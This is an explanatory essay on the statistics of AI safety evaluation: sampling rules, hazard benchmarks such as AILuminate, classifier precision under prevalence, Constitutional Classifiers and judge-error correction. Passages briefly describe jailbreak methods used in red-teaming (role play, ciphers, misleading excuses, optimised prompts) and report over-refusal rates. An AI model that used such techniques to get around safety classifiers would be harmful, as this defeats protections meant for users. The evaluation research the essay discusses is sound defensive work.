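Testers can save money by moving on to the next prompt as soon as the model fails. This doesn't affect the share of prompts that produce a failure within *k* attempts, because a prompt counts toward that rate after its first failure, whatever the remaining attempts would have shown. Nguyen and colleagues' definition of the rate explicitly allows for early stopping. However, stopping early distorts estimates of how often the model fails on a single attempt.

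Suppose a tester stops at the first failure, which comes on attempt *n*, and estimates *p* as one failure divided by *n* attempts. The probability of stopping at attempt *n* is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average of 1/*n* over repeated tests is

sum over all *n* of (1/*n*) · *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *p* · ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, the average estimate is 4.65%, nearly five times the true value. Most tests run for dozens of attempts and give an estimate near or below 2%, but one test in a hundred ends at the first attempt and gives an estimate of 100%, which pulls the average up.

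Pooling the counts from many prompts can create the opposite bias. If half the prompts have a *p* of 10% and half have a *p* of 1%, the true average is 5.5%. A tester who stops at the first failure on each prompt needs about 10 attempts for each 10% prompt and 100 for each 1% prompt. Total failures divided by total attempts is then about 1.8%, because most of the attempts are on the 1% prompts. Averaging the separate values of 1/*n* gives about 15%.

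### Stopping at the *r*-th failure

A better method, inverse sampling, is to continue until the *r*-th failure, with *r* fixed in advance at two or more. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that if the *r*-th failure comes on attempt *n*, an unbiased estimate of *p* is

(*r* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The formula leaves out the last attempt, which is always a failure because of the stopping rule. If the third failure comes on attempt 201, for example, the estimate is 2/200, or 1.0%, whereas dividing failures by attempts would give 1.5%. For rare failures, this simple ratio is too high on average by a factor of about *r*/(*r* − 1), which is 2 when *r* = 2 and 1.1 when *r* = 11.

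Haldane's formula can be derived from a simpler estimate that uses only the first attempt and equals 1 if it failed and 0 if it passed. That estimate is unbiased, since it averages *p*, but very imprecise. Given only that the *r*-th failure came on attempt *n*, the first *n* − 1 attempts must include *r* − 1 failures. Every order of passes and failures among them is equally likely, because the attempts are independent and have the same *p*. The chance that the first attempt failed is therefore (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is Haldane's formula. Replacing the simpler estimate with this chance keeps the average at *p* and removes much of the noise.

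When *r* = 1, the same approach cannot improve the crude estimate, because a tester who stops at the first failure knows whether the first attempt failed. Later attempts help determine whether the prompt fails within *k* attempts, but they add nothing to an unbiased estimate of *p*.

Inverse sampling also controls the relative error. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) reports that Haldane's estimate has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate under this stopping rule. For *r* of at least 3, its mean squared error divided by *p*² is always below 1/(*r* − 2). Stopping at the tenth failure therefore keeps the typical error below about 35% of *p*, whether *p* is 10% or 0.01%. With a fixed number of attempts, a tester can't guarantee this without already knowing roughly how large *p* is.

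The drawback is that testers can't know beforehand how long the test will take. Reaching ten failures takes *r*/*p* attempts on average, which is 1,000 at a *p* of 1% and 100,000 at 0.01%. A prompt that never fails would keep the test running forever, so in practice testers need a limit. The argument about the first attempt still works with a limit of *K* attempts. If the limit arrives before the *r*-th failure, the unbiased estimate is the number of failures divided by *K*. With *r* = 3 and a limit of 150, a prompt whose third failure comes on attempt 41 gets an estimate of 2/40, or 5%, and a prompt with one failure in 150 attempts gets 0.67%. Averaging these estimates over all the prompts gives an unbiased one-attempt rate, and most of the attempts go to the prompts that rarely fail.

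## Hazard benchmarks with equal numbers of prompts per category

Many safety benchmarks start from a list of hazards and use the same number of prompts for each. A prominent example is AILuminate, from the non-profit consortium MLCommons. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, and medical or legal advice without a disclaimer (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

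The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard. MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train on them, and has a second set of 12,000 for practice. Three contractors wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over the hazards and over two kinds of user. The "naive" user asks outright for something harmful. The "knowledgeable" user adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The system under test gives one response to each prompt, and a group of language models checks whether it violates a written standard.

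### How MLCommons computes the grade

The overall score is the number of violating responses divided by the total number of responses. Because every hazard has 1,000 prompts, this equals the simple average of the 12 hazard scores.

A score of 0.1% or less earns the grade Excellent. The other grades depend on a reference score. To set it, MLCommons takes the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores. A system with at most half the reference score is Very Good, one with up to 1.5 times is Good, one with up to three times is Fair, and anything above that is Poor. An unchanged system can therefore drop a grade when small open models improve.

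MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* specifies a naive or moderately knowledgeable user with malicious or vulnerable intent who writes in English, but it doesn't specify how often such users ask about each hazard. The prompts are artificial. Ghosh and colleagues consider real ones almost impossible to use because of users' privacy and the nature of the requests.

The paper's appendix lists about 50 ways the benchmark could mislead, along with possible remedies and which of those remedies MLCommons adopted. Two entries concern differences between the benchmark's prompts and real use. MLCommons adopted none of the remedies listed for either, such as comparing the test set with prompts from a production system.

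MLCommons drew the official and practice sets at random from one pool of prompts, so a score on the official set estimates the failure rate on that pool. The pool's relation to what people type into chatbots is unknown.

### Equal scores and unequal failure rates in use

Suppose assistant A fails on 0.6% of prompts for every hazard, while assistant B fails on 6% of prompts for specialised advice and 0.1% for each of the other 11 hazards. Both average about 0.6% across the 12 hazards. If the reference model fails on 1% of prompts for every hazard, both assistants earn a Good. Now suppose a bank deploys one of them, and 60% of the hazardous requests it receives ask for specialised advice. Assistant A would still fail on 0.6% of hazardous requests, but assistant B would fail on about 3.6%, which is 3.6 times the reference rate and in the range for Poor.

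An equal-quota average measures a system's performance across hazards, with each hazard weighted equally. The system's failure rate in use depends on how common each kind of request is. Even the 3.6% applies only to hazardous requests. If one request in 1,000 is hazardous, assistant B's failures on them make up about 0.004% of all requests.

Equal weights don't account for the severity of failures, but they are still a reasonable choice for a general benchmark. Weighting by frequency would make the weapons category almost irrelevant to the grade, although a single failure there could do far more damage than one in legal advice.

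MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, partly because different deployments face different hazards. A bank could weight the 12 hazards by their shares of its traffic, but it would need the underlying failure rates, because a grade of Good covers a threefold range of rates. MLCommons counts each violation under the prompt's hazard, even when a prompt about defamation leads to a response that helps with a crime.

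Weighting the hazards would not correct the mix of prompts within each one. The test includes no expert attackers who adapt to a system's answers, and Ghosh and colleagues expect them to succeed substantially more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. MLCommons has since drafted a separate benchmark to measure how much jailbreaks reduce a system's safety.

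A thousand prompts per hazard are enough to detect large differences. At a violation rate of 1%, the standard error for one hazard is 0.31 percentage points. But a thousand prompts are too few to confirm the top grade for a single hazard, which allows at most one violation in 1,000. A system with a true violation rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would still meet the limit in about 41% of independent samples of this size.

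Errors by the judging models can also lower a system's grade. MLCommons designed these models to miss as few violations as possible, accepting many false alarms as a result. If they wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, a perfectly safe system would average 12 flagged responses in 12,000, the limit for Excellent, and would miss that grade about 42% of the time. False alarms affect the lower grades less because the reference models' scores include them too.

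### Dividing a fixed number of prompts

Survey statisticians call groups such as the 12 hazards strata. Suppose the tester knows each stratum's share of the target population, *W*ₕ, and samples *n*ₕ cases from it at random. The stratified estimate weights the observed failure rate in each stratum by that share:

estimated failure rate = sum over strata of *W*ₕ × (observed rate in stratum *h*)

This is the same weighting by inclusion probability as before, written group by group. Because the tester samples each stratum separately, the variances add up:

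variance = sum over strata of *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

Here *p*ₕ is the true failure rate in the stratum. If the tester draws a large part of a finite stratum without repeats, that stratum's term shrinks by about the fraction sampled.

The variance depends on how the tester divides the cases between strata. Suppose 80% of the hazardous requests to an assistant concern fraud, 15% self-harm and 5% weapons, and the assistant fails on 2%, 5% and 20% of them respectively. The true overall failure rate is then 3.35%. The tester can run 1,200 prompts.

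| Sample | Fraud, self-harm and weapons prompts | Average raw rate | Standard error of the weighted overall rate, in points | Standard error of the weapons rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | about 960, 180 and 60 | 3.35% | 0.52 | about 5.2 |
| Equal quotas | 400, 400 and 400 | 9.0% | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| Proportional quotas | 960, 180 and 60 | 3.35% | 0.51 | 5.2 |
| Neyman's quotas | 816, 238 and 146 | 4.8% | 0.48 | 3.3 |

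Equal quotas give a less precise overall rate than independent draws here, although they gave a more precise one in the earlier population of one million conversations. The small high-risk group in that population produced nearly all the failures, so giving it half the sample made the estimate more precise. Here the fraud requests contribute most of the uncertainty, but equal quotas give them only a third of the prompts.

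Neyman's quotas, which favour large and variable strata, give the most precise overall rate, but the tester has to know roughly how often the system fails in each stratum before testing it. Proportional quotas require only each stratum's share and, apart from rounding, are never less precise than independent draws. Equal quotas are the best of the four for a tester who mainly wants to know about weapons or to compare the hazards.

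### Error bars that are too wide

Testers often put the pooled failure rate of an equal-quota sample into the binomial formula, as if the prompts were independent draws from the whole set of hazards. The standard error usually comes out too large. With *p̄* as the average failure rate over equally weighted strata, the variance of a single independent draw splits into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) + variance of *p*ₕ between strata

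The second part arises because an independent sample may include too many prompts from a hazard on which the system does badly. Fixed quotas prevent this, so only the first part applies to them. For the equal quotas in the table, the raw rate is 9.0%. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.83 percentage points, but the correct value is 0.79.

Such a small excess does little harm. For assistant B, whose failures are concentrated in one hazard, the binomial formula would overstate the standard error on AILuminate by about 2%. The excess becomes serious only when failure rates differ greatly between strata. If a model failed on 90% of prompts in half the strata and 10% in the other half, the binomial standard error would be 67% too large, and the tester might dismiss a real difference between two models as noise.

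The binomial formula can also understate the standard error. If the tester weights the results from the equal quotas to estimate the true rate of 3.35%, then puts that rate and the 1,200 prompts into the formula, it gives 0.52 points instead of the correct 0.59, because the weights make each fraud prompt count for more. Similar prompts also make error bars too narrow, and MLCommons let its contractors write some prompts as variants of one original.

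Fixed quotas have a link to balanced sampling in Tillé and Wilhelm's narrower survey sense. For a characteristic *x*, such as the length of a request, the condition for that kind of balance is

sum over the sample of *x*ₖ / πₖ = sum over the population of *x*ₖ

Stratified sampling meets this condition for the number of cases in each stratum, because the weights of the *n*ₕ sampled cases, each *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ, always add up to *N*ₕ. A tester with a full log of requests could also balance the sample on total request length. If longer requests fail more often, this would remove most of the error from drawing too many long ones. AILuminate has equal numbers of prompts per category but isn't balanced in this sense, because nobody knows the population totals its prompts would have to match.

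### Ten prompts per category

Equal quotas do little to help compare categories when each category has very few prompts. For *JailbreakRadar* (2024), Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. They took the categories from the combined usage policies of five AI providers. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent each prompt 50 times to Llama 2.

With ten prompts per category, one response changes a category's failure rate by ten percentage points. If a model fails on three of the ten, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If it fails on none, the upper bound is still 31%. A model that fails on three prompts in one category and six in another may be equally weak in both, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time.

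Identifying the worst of 16 categories is even harder. If a model's true failure rate were 30% in every category, at least one category would still show a rate of 60% or more in 54% of tests, and at least one would show 10% or less in 92% of tests. A bar chart of these results would suggest strengths and weaknesses that the model doesn't have.

These figures assume that all ten prompts belong in their category. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear-cut prompt in the political category, so its results provide almost no information about clear violations. The overall failure rate on the 160 prompts is more precise, with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points when the rate is 30%. Getting the same precision for every category would take about 160 prompts in each, or 2,560 in total.

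### The proportions of a dataset

Some researchers match the category proportions of a larger dataset instead of using equal quotas. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) tested four older models on prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of 21,000 harmful questions in six categories. They describe drawing 200 prompts for each type of attack, with each category represented in proportion to its share of SALAD-Bench.

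With such quotas, the raw attack success rate estimates the rate over all of SALAD-Bench without any weighting. But the dataset's proportions reflect how many questions its makers collected on each topic, and a proportional sample represents real requests only as well as the dataset does. Adding 5,000 questions about misinformation, for example, would probably have changed the overall rate even if the models' safety and attackers' plans had stayed the same.

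The published category rates also raise doubt about the quotas, because several categories may have had equal numbers of prompts. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, has a rate of 10.71% in three categories, which matches three successes in 28 prompts. GPT-4 has a rate of 21.42% for malicious use, which matches six in 28. If GPT-4's rate does come from six in 28, its 95% interval is 8% to 41%.

The mix of attacks matters as much as the mix of topics. Downey-Webb and colleagues call Llama 2 the most secure model, with an average attack success rate of 3.4%, but GPT-3.5 averaged 1.25%. The averages cover different attacks, and Llama 2's includes two that the researchers had optimised against it. Human-written attacks are the only type for which the main comparison has results for all four models. They succeeded three times against Llama 2 (1.5%) and four times against GPT-3.5 (2.0%).

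### Reweighting the prompts of a benchmark

Researchers studying language-model benchmarks asked early on how much the choice of weights matters in practice. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argued that no single weighting is correct, because the right one depends on what each user wants the model for. They tested models of that time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, on four benchmarks.

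One experiment used 100,000 sets of random weights for the individual prompts. On three of the benchmarks, reweighting could change a model's accuracy by up to 10%. On ANLI, which tests whether a statement follows from a text, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On a benchmark of news summaries, rankings almost never changed.

These results are less alarming than they sound, because the experiment is close to another way of calculating an error bar. With random weights of this kind, a model's weighted accuracy has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1), where *p* is its ordinary accuracy and *n* is the number of prompts, which is almost exactly the binomial variance. For a model with 60% accuracy on ANLI's 1,200 test prompts, the standard deviation is 1.4 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 results would typically be about 12 points apart. The swaps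 on ANLI therefore show that the top two models were nearly tied.

Random weights spread the extra emphasis over all kinds of prompts, so most of it cancels out. A real user's weights favour particular kinds, as the bank's did, and can change a score far more. Siska and colleagues came closer to such weighting by grouping prompts on which the models tended to succeed or fail together. They either kept one representative prompt per group or weighted every prompt by its distance from its group's representative. Some models moved by as many as five places in rankings of up to 14 models. Part of this movement may be noise, since keeping only the representatives leaves far fewer prompts. The groups also came from the models' results, so they don't correspond to any user's needs.

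### Choosing which answers people label

Strata can also save human labour. AILuminate's judging models label every response, and people check only a small share. A team with automatic scores like these can use them both to choose which responses people should label and to correct the estimate afterwards. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from each use separately.

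The experiments used datasets that people had already labelled in full. Each method received labels only for the cases it selected, and its estimate was compared with the true average from all the labels. Three datasets record which of two answers people preferred. In the fourth, AttributedQA, 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions, and people judged whether the evidence each system cited supported its answer. In the main experiments, each method could select a quarter of the cases.

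The researchers sorted the answers by score into ten bins, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and took the stratified average of the human labels. They used the scores only to choose which answers people labeled. Without the bins, the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, was 7% to 62% higher in the eight comparisons on preference data and more than twice as high for at least ten of the 19 AttributedQA systems.

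To use the scores for estimation, they corrected the average label in each bin:

corrected average = average label in the sample + *b* × (average score in the whole bin − average score in the sample)

Suppose people approve 50% of the sampled answers, and these answers have an average score of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the whole bin. Because the sample's average is 0.05 higher, the correction with *b* = 1 lowers the estimated approval rate to 45%.

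Without score bins, corrections of this type cut the error on preference data by 5% to 38%. After sorting into ten bins, even the best possible fixed values of *b*, which the researchers calculated from all the hidden labels, cut it by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. Answers in the same bin have similar scores, so the sample's average score can't be far off and there is little left to correct. On preference data, estimating *b* separately in each bin from the purchased labels made the error 3% to 9% larger, because each bin has few labels to estimate it from.

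This matters for judging earlier methods that combine strata with a correction based on human labels. Prediction-powered inference, from 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct an average of automatic scores. Fisch and colleagues added strata in 2024 and called the result stratified prediction-powered inference, or StratPPI. According to Liu and colleagues, StratPPI lets the strength of the correction differ between strata and uses the judge's predictions to decide how many labels each stratum gets. If such a method beats plain random sampling, most of the gain may come from the strata.

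Liu and colleagues also tested quotas that follow Neyman's rule but use the judge's uncertainty in place of the unknown spread of human labels. The error fell for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut the top bin's quota from 25 labels to five because the judge rated the answers there as almost certainly supported by the evidence, but people agreed for only 77% of them. For the system with the largest reduction in error, people's labels did not vary in the five lowest bins, so labels could be moved elsewhere without adding error.

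A team can instead spend part of its budget on a pilot and use the results to set the remaining quotas. This makes the sample depend on outcomes. If the pilot labels in a bin agree with the judge by chance, the team collects few further labels there, and those pilot labels keep a large weight in the final average. Averaging the pilot-based quotas with those based on the judge's uncertainty reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with using the judge's uncertainty alone. But the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

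Scoring most systems more accurately did not always help identify the best one. With 250 labels per system, proportional quotas identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.07% of trials, compared with 97.21% for quotas based on the judge's uncertainty. With 100 labels per system, the rates were 89.90% and 85.79%.

For teams without earlier labels from a similar task, Liu and colleagues recommend the simplest version, which is to sort the answers into perhaps five to ten bins by score, sample each bin in proportion to its size, and average the human labels, weighting each bin by its true share of the pool. This method suits estimates of the average over a whole pool. With proportional sampling, a team looking for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would need about 10,000 labels to expect one example. It could use fewer only if the scores put nearly all the failures in one small bin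 and it sampled that bin more heavily.

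## Safety classifiers tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases

AI companies use safety classifiers to stop dangerous requests and answers. A classifier either flags a piece of text as harmful or lets it pass. A judge that scores a model's answers in an evaluation does the same job. Testers often run both on sets with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, which is balancing by label.

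Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) and accuracy (the share of all cases that the classifier gets right) depend on both these rates and the proportion of harmful cases in the test set.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven public safety benchmarks into one balanced test, with about 200 items from each. Hu balanced the labels because a test made only of harmful items rewards a model that flags everything. Llama 3.1 8B came close to doing this, flagging 92% of the harmful items and 85% of the harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B erred the other way, flagging only 10% of the harmless items but missing 54% of the harmful ones.

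Testing on harmful and harmless conversations in their natural proportions has other drawbacks. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, and a tester has to read about a million conversations to find 1,000 harmful ones.

### Precision and prevalence

The table shows how a hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would perform on a balanced test and on a million conversations, of which one in 1,000 is harmful.

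| | Balanced test | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful cases flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless cases | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 10 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 99.0% |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both columns. Precision falls from 99% to about 9% because real traffic has 999 times as many harmless cases that could cause a false alarm. With π as the prevalence of harmful cases, *s* as the sensitivity and *f* as the false-positive rate,

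precision = π*s* / ( π*s* + (1 − π)*f* )

*Reflex-Guard* (2026), a classifier paper, describes a dataset in which 50.9% of prompts are harmful and says this near-balance prevents misleading accuracy. A classifier can't score well on such a dataset by giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy can still mislead because it is measured on a set where about half of the prompts are harmful.

A tester who knows the prevalence can correct the measured precision by weighting the test cases, here by counting each harmless case 999 times as heavily as each harmful one. The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on only ten false alarms. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so precision in real traffic could be from 5% to 17%. A tester who mainly wants to know precision in real traffic should collect many more harmless cases than harmful ones.

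Prevalence can also change which classifier is best. Hu scores each one by its expected cost,

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where λ says how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. With equal costs and a harmful share of 5% or less, OLMo 2 7B comes out best of the general-purpose models, although it misses more than half of the harmful items. That says more about the choice of λ than about OLMo. At a prevalence of 5%, OLMo's cost is about 0.12, while a classifier that never flagged anything would cost only 0.05. When harm is rare, anyone who thinks a classifier worth running at all must believe that a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

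### When error rates carry over

Weighting results by label can't correct for unrepresentative cases within each label. The sensitivity measured in a test applies to real traffic only if the harmful test cases are representative of the harmful cases in that traffic. Likewise, the false-positive rate applies only if the harmless test cases are representative of the harmless ones.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested this on posts from the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Human reviewers judged 2.7% of 1,000 posts drawn uniformly at random to be unsafe, compared with 83.7% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation system had already flagged. The flagged posts were spread evenly over nine labels, such as threats and nudity. The false-positive rates below follow from the published figures.

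| Classifier and posts | Precision | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, random posts | 55% | 67% | about 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.5, flagged posts | 88% | 97% | about 68% |
| Llama Guard 4, random posts | 9% | 42% | about 11% |
| Llama Guard 4, flagged posts | 93% | 53% | about 20% |

Gemini's false-positive rate is about 45 times as high on the flagged posts as on the random sample, and its sensitivity is 97% compared with 67%. A change in prevalence alone would not have affected these last two columns. Bluesky's system had already wrongly flagged the harmless posts in the flagged group, so they probably look harmful to other classifiers too. The unsafe posts in that group are ones that a moderation system was able to catch, which would explain why Gemini finds more of them. The random sample contains fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so the 95% interval for the 67% figure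 runs from roughly 45% to 84%, which is still well below 97%.

A tester who had only the flagged posts and the true prevalence would predict a precision of about 4% for Gemini on random posts. The measured precision was 55%. The formula is correct, but selecting posts by another classifier's verdict is outcome selection, and it distorted both rates used in the formula.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

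The harmful prompts in *Reflex-Guard*'s test come from jailbreak collections, and the harmless ones all come from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. A classifier could do well on such a test by recognising the style of each source. To prevent this, some testers pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. *Membrane* (2026) calls this the established method for measuring over-refusal (refusing requests that a model should answer) and names the benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench as examples.

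*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent public set of this kind from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Its 1,235 tasks cover weapons of mass destruction, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Each task pairs an adversarial prompt, which may use role play or disguised wording to get harmful help, with a benign prompt that has similar keywords and a clearly innocent purpose. In-house red teamers wrote 496 of the pairs, and the other 739 come from an earlier benchmark, FORTRESS. There are English and Korean versions of 565 tasks. The other 670 tasks mention particular places or institutions and have four versions, one for each combination of language and setting (American or Korean).

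The two halves of each pair produce separate scores. To score the response to the adversarial prompt, a panel of language models answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains specific harmful information. More dangerous information counts for up to three times as much. The over-refusal score is the percentage of benign prompts that the model refuses. Lee and colleagues built the set to test chat models, but the design suits classifiers equally well.

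Pairs like these show whether a system can distinguish a request's intent from its vocabulary. The over-refusal score doesn't estimate how often the system refuses ordinary users, since few of them ask about topics so close to weapons or terrorism.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how much a false-positive rate can vary between sources of harmless prompts. One of its judges, a language model told to act as a security analyst, caught 93% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall. But it flagged 40.6% of the prompts from OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions, and 91.1% of a set of harmless emails. The overall rate therefore depends on how many prompts the testers took from each source, and it would badly mislead a company that wanted to screen emails.

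### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented case of a company measuring sensitivity and false alarms on separate samples. One classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the model's answer as it appears, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trains them on examples that language models write from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

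In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of their classifiers that blocks help with chemical weapons. They made the harmful prompts by applying combinations of known jailbreak techniques, new attacks and text transformations such as ciphers to ten forbidden questions. They dropped prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training, since such prompts had usually lost their meaning. With the classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked over 95% of 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

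The harmless set was 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on these by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points. An earlier prototype had held up well in more than 3,000 hours of red teaming but refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so a test on attacks alone would not have shown that it was unusable.

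The choice of harmless cases mattered here too:

| Harmless cases | Refusals due to the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Users' chemistry questions in WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

A chemist who used Claude for advanced work could therefore expect far more refusals than the 0.38% suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer false alarms on difficult chemistry questions, which suggests that the classifiers had trouble interpreting them.

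Calculating the classifiers' precision from the two main results requires knowing how often Claude.ai users ask for help with chemical weapons. If one conversation in 100,000 includes such a request, and the classifiers catch 95% of those, only about one refusal in 400 is correct. The 95% may be too high for real attackers, who can look for whatever technique works best. It may also be too high because Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false alarms in WildChat and OR-Bench. They did not tune the thresholds on Claude.ai traffic, so the refusal rate there doesn't have this problem.

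### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less compute and judges each answer together with the request. A probe reads the model's internal activations, which takes almost no extra compute, and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. In a trial on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the probe sends on nearly all the harmful exchanges, they are about 18 times as common in what the second classifier receives as in all traffic, so a larger share of that classifier's flags are correct.

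Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
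| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but most of that drop seems to have little to do with the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of system with a newer constitution and stricter thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which is a fairer baseline for the new system's 0.050%.

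The evidence that the production system is more robust is also weaker than the rates suggest. At the previous generation's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Even if the queries were independent, they would have a 12% chance of turning up one vulnerability or none. Gray Swan's contests showed that red-team queries are not independent, which weakens the comparison further.

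False alarm rates were fairly similar across two sources of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifier thresholds of the first three systems so that 0.1% of WildChat conversations would trigger a refusal. (For the two-classifier system, they set the second classifier's threshold this way, with that classifier running alone.) The rates on Anthropic's traffic were 0.036% to 0.073%, within a factor of three of the target. WildChat represents Claude's users much better than a set of difficult chemistry questions would.

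### Failure rates with an imperfect judge

A judge's errors also distort the measured failure rate of the model it scores. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that a judge is often a highly imperfect stand-in for the real criterion.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. The judge flags a share *s* of the failures and a share *f* of the passes, so on average

measured rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

In the invented population of a million conversations, the assistant fails in 0.11% of them. A judge with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 1.10% as failures, ten times the true rate, and nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms. On a set of hard cases where the assistant fails 20% of the time, the same judge would flag 19.8%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. A judge that looks very accurate on a difficult benchmark can therefore be useless for measuring failures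 in ordinary traffic.

The equation can be solved for the true rate. Writing *m* for the measured rate and collecting the terms in *p* gives *m* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*, and so

*p* = ( *m* − *f* ) / ( *s* − *f* )

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator removes the false alarms the judge would raise if the model never failed. The denominator scales up the rest to account for missed failures. If *s* and *f* are equal, the judge flags passes at the same rate as failures, so no correction can recover the failure rate.

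The correction needs accurate values for the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*. A small error in *f* changes the corrected rate by about (1 − *p*)/(*s* − *f*) times that error, while a small error in *s* changes it by about *p*/(*s* − *f*) times that error. At a failure rate *p* of 0.11%, an error in *f* therefore has about 900 times the effect of an equal error in *s*. If the tester assumes a sensitivity of 85% instead of 95%, the corrected rate rises only to 0.12%. Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.9% instead of 1.0% raises it to 0.22%, and assuming 1.2% makes it negative.

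Measuring *f* well enough can take more labelling than measuring the failure rate without the judge. People would have to check about 40,000 answers that are really passes to bring the standard error of *f* down to 0.05 percentage points. They could estimate the failure rate with the same standard error by labelling only 4,400 randomly drawn answers and counting the failures.

### Judges whose error rates are uncertain

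More efficient methods use the human labels for both purposes at once. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start with a small random sample that both people and the judge have labelled, and a much larger one with the judge's verdicts only. Maximum likelihood looks for the values of *p*, *s* and *f* that make all these labels most probable. For *n* human-labelled answers and *J* answers with only the judge's verdict, the variance of the estimated failure rate is approximately

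( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) × ( 1 − ρ² × *J* / (*n* + *J*) )

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the judge in the example, it is only about 0.09, because most of the flags are false alarms. Even an unlimited number of judged answers would then improve the estimate no more than adding 10% more human labels would. If the false-positive rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, ρ² would be 0.87, and unlimited judged answers would improve the estimate as much as having 7.5 times as many human labels.

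Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would help much more. If the tester knew *s* and *f* exactly, 100 judged answers for every human-labelled one would make even the first judge's estimate as precise as one from almost ten times as many human labels. In practice testers know the rates only roughly, so Shen and colleagues use a method called constrained maximum likelihood. It calculates 75% credible intervals for *s* and *f* from the human-labelled sample, then finds the most likely failure rate with both error rates confined to those intervals.

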